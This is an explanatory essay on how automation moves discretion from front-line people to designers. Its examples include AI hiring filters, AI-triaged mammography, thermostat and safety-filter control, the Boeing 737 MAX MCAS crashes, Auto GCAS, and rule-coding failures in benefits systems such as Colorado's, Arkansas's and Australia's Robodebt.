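### When an early stage settles the outcome

The person who makes the last choice in a process does not always determine the whole outcome. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) explains why. It examines Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and identifies five complications that arise because many real processes have several stages, some automated and some manual.

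Their central point about discretion is that automation at an early stage can rule out later outcomes despite human input. Human input may also be adequate in general but never reach some of the people affected. The employer in the example could truthfully say that recruiters choose everyone it hires. The recruiters also consider and reject 515 other applicants, but no person looks at the remaining 9,125 applications, 91% of the total.

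It is also unclear whether the decision is the score, the comparison with the threshold or the recruiter's choice. Nor is it clear whether a stage is significant because of what it could do to anyone or only because of what it does to a particular person. An applicant who passes the filter and gets the job has not been harmed by it, although it could have ended their application. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), a Dutch court held that merely submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect on them.

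The last complication is that focusing on the final step can distract from the steps before it. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thought this might be the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the options that the final decision-maker sees.

The argument that a filter decides cases is strongest when the filter deletes the applications it rejects. If recruiters can open the rejected applications and sometimes do, the filter makes some outcomes less likely but doesn't rule them out. A clerk who throws away every application without a degree certificate also settles those cases before a manager sees them. Replacing that clerk with a program moves the clerk's discretion to whoever sets the program's rule.

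### Two experiments in hiring

Recruiters may ignore applicants whom a computer has filtered out, even when they are free to consider them. In one of their two experiments, Aka and colleagues randomly assigned 25,536 applicants for the junior software job to a process that began with micro1's AI interview. Of these, 6,403 completed the interview and 287 passed. The platform then forwarded all 25,536 to recruiters, who could shortlist anyone for 35 interviews with a hiring manager. But the recruiters did not consider applicants who had skipped the AI interview, and concentrated on those who had passed it.

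The label was formally advice, but recruiters had thousands of applications to get through and used it as a filter. They were unlikely ever to consider many of the applicants they were allowed to choose. The interview requirement had already filtered out three-quarters of the applicants, who did not complete the 30-to-40-minute interview.

The hiring manager, who didn't know which process each finalist had come through, passed 19 of these 35 finalists, compared with 12 of 35 in a control group that recruiters had shortlisted without AI interviews. That gap of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 11.8, so it could be chance. It grew to 26 points and became statistically significant after Aka and colleagues adjusted for applicants' characteristics. Their other experiment is stronger evidence that the information is valuable. All the applicants in it had completed the AI interview, but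 only some recruiters saw the results. The hiring manager passed 46% of the finalists chosen by recruiters who saw the results and 29% of those chosen by recruiters who didn't. Two of the four authors have ties to micro1.

Neither result shows how the ignored applicants would have done, but the researchers checked LinkedIn for some of them five months later. Of those who had skipped the interview, 16% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who had taken it and failed. The researchers think completing the interview mainly reflects how keenly someone is looking for work. An applicant's predicted chance of passing was only weakly related to whether they dropped out, after accounting for their résumé and background.

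In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) measured more of the missing outcomes by advertising three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigning more than 3,000 applicants to different procedures. Compared with no interview, requiring a recorded interview with no interviewer present cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and requiring a live online interview cut it by 17 points. The recorded interviews deterred many of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete one.

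Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored 1,019 of the applicants. The researchers looked up the applicants' careers a year later, so they had outcomes even for people whom the recruiters, the AI or both would have rejected. The AI's scores generally predicted employment and seniority at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores did. The share of women on the AI's shortlists would also have been over 10 percentage points higher. This is good evidence that a computer can rank interviews better than recruiters do, but the test isn't completely independent, because most Fortune 100 companies use the same tool and its scores may partly predict who gets past other employers' filters.

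### One reading or two

Breast cancer screening is a better-measured example, because many of the cancers it misses are diagnosed later. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with having software decide whether each mammogram needed one reading or two. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022.

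*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%, using a threshold of 9.8, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. An interim analysis covered 39,996 women in the AI group. The software failed to score 306 of them, and the rest divided as follows.

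| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 |

This filter removed the second opinion on some images, but a radiologist still looked at every image and could recall any woman, whatever her score. The radiologists also used their judgement on the flagged examinations, since they recalled only 189 of the 490 women, of whom 136 had cancer.

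Over the whole trial, the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with nearly the same rate of false alarms.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence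 interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI procedure met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues had raised this concern about cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 of those with AI and 45 without.

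The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the filter. Radiologists also saw the risk scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more, so it was advising as well as filtering. All the readings were done at a single centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

AI triage has also preserved cancer detection in other trials and studies. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, detection averaged 1.02 times the usual rate, with almost no variation between studies. But the researchers in each study had set the threshold to match the screening programme's past sensitivity, which partly explains why the results were so similar.

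A hospital could go further and stop reading low-risk mammograms altogether. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an earlier study in which a cautious threshold cut the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. In MASAI's interim figures, leaving scores of 1 to 7 unread would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers that screening found. The researchers know about those six only because a radiologist read all 30,464 examinations. A hospital that left low-risk examinations unread would learn of missed cancers only when they caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening.

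## What is decided when a computer controls a machine?

The thermostat in the housing office makes more decisions than any other computer there, though it is the least noticed. If it checks the room once a minute, it decides 1,440 times a day how hard to run the boiler, a task few caseworkers would want. Cruise controls and autopilots work on the same principle. Some controllers also change what a driver or pilot has just asked for, which can take away a much more important choice.

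### From target to correction

A thermostat responds to the error, the difference between the target and the measured temperature. Simple algebra is enough to calculate how much of that error the thermostat can remove.

Let y be the room temperature and u the heating's setting, on a scale where a setting of 20 brings the room to 20 degrees in calm weather. A disturbance d, such as wind, changes the temperature by a few degrees, so y = u + d. The target r is 20, and today a cold wind lowers the temperature by 5 degrees, so d = −5.

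In open loop, the system uses the target as the setting, u = r. The room reaches 20 − 5 = 15 degrees and stays there, because nothing measures the shortfall. In closed loop, the controller adds a correction in proportion to the error:

u = r + K(r − y)

The gain, K, determines how strongly the controller reacts to each degree of error. Substituting this into y = u + d gives y = r + K(r − y) + d. Collecting the terms in y gives (1 + K)y = (1 + K)r + d, and therefore:

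y = r + d/(1 + K)

With K = 9, the room settles at 20 − 5/10 = 19.5 degrees. The setting is then 24.5, because nine times the remaining half degree is 4.5. The controller works without a wind gauge and would respond in the same way to an open window.

The half-degree error remains because an error of zero would produce no correction. A higher gain makes it smaller, and K = 99 would give 19.95 degrees. However, the formula only describes a room that has settled. If each correction depends on a reading from one step earlier, a gain of 9 is far too high. A reading of 15 leads to a setting of 65, which heats the room to 60 degrees, and the next setting would be −340. A gain of 0.5 is stable but leaves the room at about 16.7 degrees. Engineers often let the correction build up instead. If the controller adds half of each new error to its previous setting, the room goes from 15 to 17.5 to 18.75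 degrees and approaches 20.

Feedback cannot correct a faulty measurement. Suppose the thermometer reads 5 degrees too low while the wind is still blowing. With a gain of 9, the room settles at 24 degrees but the display shows 19, so anyone who checks it will think the heating is working well.

### What the person still decides

The office staff set the target temperature and decide when to switch the system off. They can also set limits, such as a minimum of 5 degrees overnight to protect the pipes. An engineer chose the gain. A caretaker who used to adjust the boiler by hand through the day has lost that choice, but it was not very valuable if the only aim was to keep the room at 20 degrees.

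The loss of discretion is greater if the caretaker's adjustments served several aims. A caretaker might let an empty meeting room cool to save fuel, while the controller would keep heating it. Discretion over the target can also move to someone else. If the landlord locks the dial at 19, the controller works as before, but the landlord now chooses the temperature instead of the staff.

### Correcting a person's commands

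A safety filter takes a command from a person or another controller and changes it only if carrying it out would break a safety condition. Unlike a hiring filter, it restricts what someone can do rather than what they can see.

Many safety filters rely on a control barrier function, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in a simple version is:

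choose the u that minimises (u − u_requested)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The first part picks the allowed command closest to the requested one. The second part limits how quickly the margin may shrink, and the limit gets stricter as the margin gets smaller.

For example, suppose a warehouse worker drives a motorised trolley towards a wall. The margin h is the distance x to the wall, and it shrinks at the approach speed v. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5x. The worker asks for 3 metres per second throughout.

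| Distance to wall | Fastest allowed speed | Speed applied | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 3 m/s | 0 |
| 6 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 0 |
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the trolley is 6 metres from the wall. Two seconds later it is about 2.2 metres away, and two seconds after that about 0.8 metres. In theory it never reaches the wall, even if the worker wants to park it there.

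The size of the cut measures how much discretion the filter removes at that moment. At 4 metres, the worker asked for 3 metres per second and got 2. A more cautious worker who asked for 1 would have got it, though speeds above 2 would still have been unavailable. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) defines the same quantity for a small drone, as the applied acceleration minus the requested one. In its equations, this difference acts on the drone's ordinary controller as an extra input, much as the cold wind acts on the heating.

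The trolley example assumes that a vehicle can change speed instantly, which a real vehicle cannot do. The drone example drops this assumption, so the drone's filter has to respect limits on acceleration as well as distance. If the drone is already too fast and too close, there may be no command that satisfies every limit.

The person giving the commands may not know where the limits are. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) describes an operator who sets targets, a designer who builds the ordinary controller and a second designer who builds the filter. Only the second designer knows the barrier function, which defines the limits. The operator could therefore ask for something unsafe without realising it, and see only that the machine does something else. The filter's designer has almost all the discretion over the limits.

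How a filter intervenes can matter more to people than how often it does. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. One group drove with a "last-resort" filter, which left the driver alone until the car reached the edge of the safe region and then took over completely. A second group's filter intervened earlier but stayed close to the driver's own steering and pedal inputs. A third group had no filter.

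The gentler filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but it changed the drivers' inputs less, by an average of 0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale. Drivers using it also reported a significantly stronger sense of control. The time each filter spent intervening was therefore a misleading measure of how much control it took from drivers.

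Drivers with the gentler filter had significantly fewer failures, mainly from leaving the track, than those with no filter. Their sense of control was not significantly lower, so Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter did not compromise human agency. That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of 25 to 29 people, and a driver can feel in control while a computer adjusts the steering for almost a third of the session.

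### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Airliners have used a related idea, flight envelope protection, since the 1980s. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. In normal operation, the computers of an Airbus A320 will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 lets the pilot exceed its bank limit. Beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep going.

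A hard limit is useful to a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back and rely on the computers to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. A soft limit is useful in an emergency that the designers did not foresee. Regulators require an airliner with a limit load of 2.5 times the force of gravity to withstand one and a half times that load, or 3.75 times the force of gravity. A pilot who exceeds the 2.5 limit might damage the aircraft but save everyone on board, and a hard limit prevents the pilot from doing so. The better choice depends on whether pilots more often misjudge the aircraft's limits or have a good reason to exceed them.

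After certain failures, the A320's computers drop some of their hard limits and give the pilots more direct control. The pilots therefore regain discretion when they are likely to be busiest and the aircraft responds differently from usual.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX added its own commands to the pilots' instead of limiting theirs. Boeing introduced it because the aircraft's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and this angle seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

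The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

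The pilots had three ways to respond:

| Action | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the control column | Raises the nose | Doesn't stop MCAS, and takes more force as the stabiliser moves |
| Press the electric trim switches | Stops or reverses the stabiliser | MCAS can start again five seconds after release |
| Turn off power to the trim motor | Stops MCAS | The pilots must first recognise the problem, then turn a wheel by hand |

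In principle, then, the pilots could override MCAS throughout. But the manual and the training did not mention MCAS. Boeing had proposed leaving it out of the manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had agreed. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was active. The same faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which divided the crew's attention.

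Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within about three seconds and fully reverse each movement of the stabiliser. It treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than a single one. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation at low speed, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Two uncorrected activations were then enough to reach the physical limit of 4.2 degrees.

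A different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. They cut the power to the trim motor and landed safely, but it took them about 3 minutes and 40 seconds and a dozen activations to find that solution, and they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Pilots could therefore override the computer, but only if they had enough time to work out how.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes a similar sequence. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor gave a false reading that reached 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3. MCAS activated four times. During the first, which lasted nine seconds, the captain pulled on the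 column with more than 90 pounds of force.

The third activation did not move the stabiliser, which suggests that the crew had cut the power to its motor. The power must have been back on by the fourth, which pushed the nose down further. The force on the control column reached as much as 110 pounds, but the aircraft kept diving. Less than four minutes had passed since the first activation. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible. The engines had also stayed at their take-off setting.

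Official investigators disagreed about the pilots' part in this. *Uncommanded Inputs* (Werfelman, 2023) reports that the Ethiopian bureau named the repeated nose-down commands as the probable cause. *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* (Fear of Landing) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board also wanted the crew's handling of the emergency included. Both could be right. The crew may have missed a way out, but a design relies far too heavily on pilots if one faulty sensor can start such an emergency and they have a few minutes to solve it.

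The pilots kept their authority over the aircraft throughout, but they could achieve fewer outcomes as the stabiliser moved and the column became harder to pull.

### An automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter has also saved pilots, by taking over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulling it up. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Such crashes can happen when a hard turn makes the pilot faint, or when a pilot concentrating on a target doesn't notice the ground approaching.

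The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, which would cover nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths if the underlying figures are right. The two organisations developed the system together with NASA, so their figures are not independent, and nobody can be certain what a pilot would have done without help. There is little doubt in some cases, such as the one described in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, where a trainee had lost consciousness when the system pulled the aircraft up.

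The computer displaces no discretion when the pilot is unconscious, because the pilot still has formal authority over the aircraft but cannot use it. A conscious pilot briefly loses some discretion, but two features keep that loss small. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, which leaves pilots free to fly low on purpose. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

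MCAS also had a safety purpose and moved an aircraft without a pilot's request. But it could keep acting on a false reading while the aircraft was climbing normally. The pilots did not know it was there, which made their ability to override it much less useful.

### How supervisors lose practice

Pilots and plant operators who mostly supervise a controller can lose the ability to take over from it. Bainbridge explained in 1983, using the example of industrial plants, that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes the process swing around its target. After years of watching a screen, an expert may therefore control the process like a beginner when something goes wrong.

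People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would never acquire. Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Some manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor in an emergency may have to act at once.

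Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Feedback makes it harder by hiding faults as they develop. In the heating example, if the disturbance doubles from −5 to −10, the room cools only from 19.5 to 19 degrees, while the setting rises from 24.5 to 29. Someone who watches only the temperature would hardly notice until the boiler reached its maximum, after which the room would cool quickly.

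Operators can lose discretion through lack of practice, even if neither the software nor anyone's authority changes. They may still switch to manual, but each year without practice makes it less likely that doing so would help. Some operators seem to have resisted this. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

More recent work gives the argument some support. In a later review, also called *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch concluded that the problems remain unresolved and that Bainbridge had anticipated issues that led to accidents. Oh and colleagues warn that long use of their driving filter could make people rely on it too much and hinder their unassisted skills, but each of their drivers used it for only ten minutes. The 737 MAX accidents are weaker evidence than they might appear, because the crews were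 flying by hand when MCAS activated and their main difficulty was working out what was happening. Still, the Lion Air investigation found that pilots moving to the new model did not review the runaway stabiliser procedure, although Boeing was counting on them to remember it.

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is unrealistic, having them practise on a simulator. Unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so training also has to cover general problem-solving strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give operators the fewest chances to practise. Boeing, however, had an incentive to minimise training for the 737 MAX. One purpose of MCAS was to make the aircraft handle so much like the previous model that pilots would need no simulator training to fly it.

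## What is decided when a computer administers rules?

A flight computer gets feedback many times a second, while a benefits program may get none unless a claimant complains. Much therefore depends on the program's rule and the people who wrote it.

### From statute to code to award

Suppose a legislature passes the housing office's rule as a statute. The statute sets an award at 600 a month minus half of any monthly income above 200, and allows the office to pay more in cases of hardship. A programmer still has to decide what "monthly income" means before the program can pay anyone.

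The statute doesn't specify how to convert weekly pay into monthly income, so the programmer has to choose a method. If the program counts the pay received each month, a claimant who earns 175 a week has an income of 700 and an award of 350 in a month with four paydays. In a month with five, their income is 875 and the award falls to 262.50. The programmer could instead spread the year's pay evenly, which gives an income of 758.33 and an award of 320.83 every month. Both methods pay 3,850 over the year. Treating every month as four weeks gives an award of 350 each month, or 4,200 a year.

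The program also needs rules for which figure to trust when the tax office's record of someone's pay differs from their payslip, and for what to do when a claimant leaves the income box empty. The hardship clause is the hardest to program because the word "may" doesn't specify a formula. The programmer could send hardship requests to a caseworker, write a narrow definition of hardship or leave the clause out.

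In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron explained why programmers' choices often distort the policy they are coding. Computer languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, and few programmers know benefits law well. Programmers may also be tempted to leave out complicated exceptions. For example, American law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still more. A programmer might code only the three-month limit.

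Citron's examples show that the choice can come at almost any stage, including some that hardly look like rules.

| Stage | What the programmer settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Who can apply | In 2005, Florida's online menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf |
| Definitions | What counts as an expense | Colorado's system refused to count phone bills when it assessed households for food stamps |
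| Limits | When to consider special circumstances | Some Medicaid systems paid for 10 services when a provider claimed 12, and left any exception to a later review |
| Help line | Which problems callers can report | Colorado's phone menu offered nine choices, none of them for food stamps or Medicaid |

Florida's eligibility workers could not correct the first of these, because the online form was the only way to apply.

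The law already covered some of these cases. Florida law let relatives apply, and federal rules counted phone bills as an expense. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to some patients with breast or cervical cancer, using income and asset limits that no law authorised. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Many errors got through even though caseworkers had the final say on the computer's decisions.

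Citron treats both gaps and errors as rulemaking, since either can change the entitlements of thousands of people without public debate. This describes their effects fairly, but a programmer who chooses between lawful readings of "monthly income" has gained discretion over the rule, while one who invents an unlawful income limit has made a mistake. Testing the code against the statute can catch the mistake, but someone with the authority to do so must decide what "monthly income" means.

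Programmers can also influence which rules officials adopt. Citron cites a legal services worker in Massachusetts who described technology specialists talking officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate.

### From street level to system level

The programmer's growing influence is part of a longer change in how large agencies work. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) divides this change into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials decide individual cases with wide discretion and use computers mainly to keep records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer leads the assessment and officials mostly enter data or approve results. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, while staff design the system, manage it, or deal with questions and objections.

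Dutch student grants went through all three. Officials originally judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to give. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave some women smaller grants, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

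Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But each automated step required staff to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 law specified the assessment in detail. After that, staff typed in students' forms, the computer decided, and a person considered a case only if the student objected. About ten years later, students were starting to enter their own data, so the typing jobs began to disappear too.

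Speeding fines changed more suddenly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case. Then a new law made most traffic offences an administrative matter, with fixed penalties. Cameras photographed number plates, and a central agency's computers turned the data into fines. A driver could still appeal to the prosecutor, but could no longer get a reduction by proving that a traffic sign had been missing.

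Bovens and Zouridis concluded that system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts had become the new equivalents of street-level officials, because they choose the definitions and decide how to interpret vague terms. For example, designers coded a reading of the rules on students' travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. The legislature, which wrote the detailed 1986 law, also gained much of the grant officials' discretion, and in 1990 it gained some of the prosecutors' discretion.

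Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (2020) with two newer Dutch cases. When parents register a birth, the Social Insurance Bank receives the data and prepares an application for child benefit, which the parents check. In 2014 the computer decided 77% of these applications. Officials handled the rest, either because the system had marked them as a possible fraud risk or because the family had ties abroad and the databases lacked the necessary facts. At the tax authority, the computer decided about 90% of the 11 million returns filed each year. Fraud-risk rules in the software selected the remaining 1.1 million or so for officials, so the program was filtering as well as administering.

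In both agencies, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the old software. The tax authority's figure for someone's income also goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to work out means-tested benefits. Mistakes can be awkward to correct because some of the systems could not delete a withdrawn decision, only add a note that it was wrong.

Zouridis and colleagues found two more groups with a good deal of freedom. One is a small team of software developers at the agency that collects traffic fines, who work in a separate building and devise improvements to its systems. The other is data analysts at other agencies, who look for patterns that might reveal fraud or common errors. Managers or ministers still have to approve what these groups propose, and Zouridis and colleagues call for more research on how closely they control this work. The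 evidence that individual officials lost discretion is therefore stronger than the evidence that developers now hold it.

### Three forms of automation

How much a designer can decide also depends on where the program's rule comes from. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three forms of automation.

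| Form | Example | Whose discretion shrinks | Who gains discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding an existing rule | Software that checks eligibility for a benefit | Officials who could consider facts that the form leaves out | Programmers, where the rule is vague |
| Imitating past human judgements | Software that grades essays as teachers did | Teachers who would have judged each new essay | Whoever selects the past grades and decides how closely to match them |
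| Learning a rule from outcomes | Software that ranks university applicants by their predicted grades | Admissions staff who weighed several aims | Whoever chooses the outcome to predict |

Coding an existing rule into software mainly removes people's chance to notice that an unexpected fact matters. The Dutch fines and the American benefits systems are examples of rules coded this way, and none of their problems required machine learning.

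Imitation is useful when people can recognise a good decision but can't state their rule. It may reduce differences between strict and lenient teachers. But the program could produce similar grades using different criteria. If good essays tend to use sophisticated vocabulary, a program that rewards long words might match teachers' grades fairly well without checking whether an essay makes sense. The British medical school that trained a program on its old admission decisions also used imitation, and the staff who had made those decisions continued to influence admissions without looking at the new applicants.

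Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call the third form predictive optimization. It automates the writing of the rule, and either a person or a computer can then apply it. A university that predicts applicants' grades no longer has to debate how much weight to give an exam result, because the data determine the weight that predicts best. The debate is then about whether grades are the right target. This can make a previously hidden choice of goal explicit, but other aims, such as admitting students with varied interests, are hard to fit into a single target.

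The choice of target can have large effects. A US healthcare system wanted to find patients who would benefit from extra care, and its software predicted their future costs. Black patients tended to cost less than equally ill patients of other races, so the software underestimated how much they would benefit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that if the healthcare system really wanted to cut costs, its managers had chosen a suitable target for a questionable goal rather than made a technical mistake.

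### Care hours, debts and relief grants

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled residents would get. *The Automated Administrative State* says this replaced home visits by nurses. But in the case Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe, an assessor still visited and filled in a form. The assessor answered no to a question about foot problems, because the person was an amputee, and the algorithm reduced their care.

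In a 2018 article for The Verge, Colin Lecher reported that a woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Anyone in the room could have seen that this was absurd. But the assessor who visited no longer made the decision, and the form had no place to record the fact that mattered.

When residents sued, agency officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. They and their partners had missed errors that the residents found, and often lacked the expertise to detect them. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, a federal court barred the agency from using the system. The assessors had clearly lost discretion, but it is harder to say that the officials had gained it, since they could not have known what they were choosing.

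Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation and had far larger effects. From 2015, the government compared people's welfare records with annual income figures from the tax office. When the system lacked details of someone's earnings, it spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and used this average to work out how much welfare they should have received.

Suppose a benefit pays 500 a fortnight, minus half of any fortnightly income above 200. Someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and correctly receives 500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Their income for the year is 26,000, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 100, so the system calculates an overpayment of 400 a fortnight, or 5,200 in total, although the person owes nothing. Averaging did not cause this error for the housing claimant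 with weekly pay, because they earned the same every week and claimed all year.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Senior officials and ministers had adopted averaging; it did not result from programmers misreading a statute. The computer let them apply it to more people than staff could have handled by checking individual payslips.

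South Africa's relief grant for people with little or no income raised a similar question about what a number means. The social security agency checked applicants' bank accounts automatically and refused those who had received more than a set amount in a month. But a deposit might be a loan, or money the applicant was holding for a relative. In January 2025, in a case that the Institute for Economic Justice helped bring, the High Court in Pretoria rejected several of the grant's rules, including its online-only applications and its broad definition of income. The government then asked for permission to appeal.

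### Feedback before and after the decision

A person handling any of these cases could, in principle, have stopped to ask whether the rule made sense. *Street level algorithms*, by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, presents this as the main difference between officials and software. An official can refine their understanding of the rule before deciding an unfamiliar case, whereas a program's rule changes only after the decision, if it changes at all.

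Facebook's ban on nudity is an example. After mothers protested in 2008, Facebook made an exception for breastfeeding photographs. Its moderators then had to decide whether the baby had to be feeding when the photograph was taken, and whether the exception covered an older child or an animal. They could discuss the purpose of the exception before they settled each kind of case, whereas an algorithm trained to detect nudity would classify a photograph according to the examples it was trained on.

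This contrast is slightly overstated. Officials often apply a rule without reflection, especially when they are short of time, and some have no authority to depart from it. A designer can also make a program stop for human input, as the Dutch child benefit system does when a birth abroad leaves it without enough data. But the designer has to anticipate which kinds of cases should make it stop. The Arkansas form contained a valid answer to every question, so the software detected nothing unusual.

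Even when feedback arrives, it may correct only a single case. Changing the software can correct a rule for everybody at once, but someone has to decide to do it. The royal commission recounted how a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept raising debts by averaging until November 2019. In Colorado, newspapers reported the unlawful limits for cancer patients in 2005, but programmers did not remove them until 2007.

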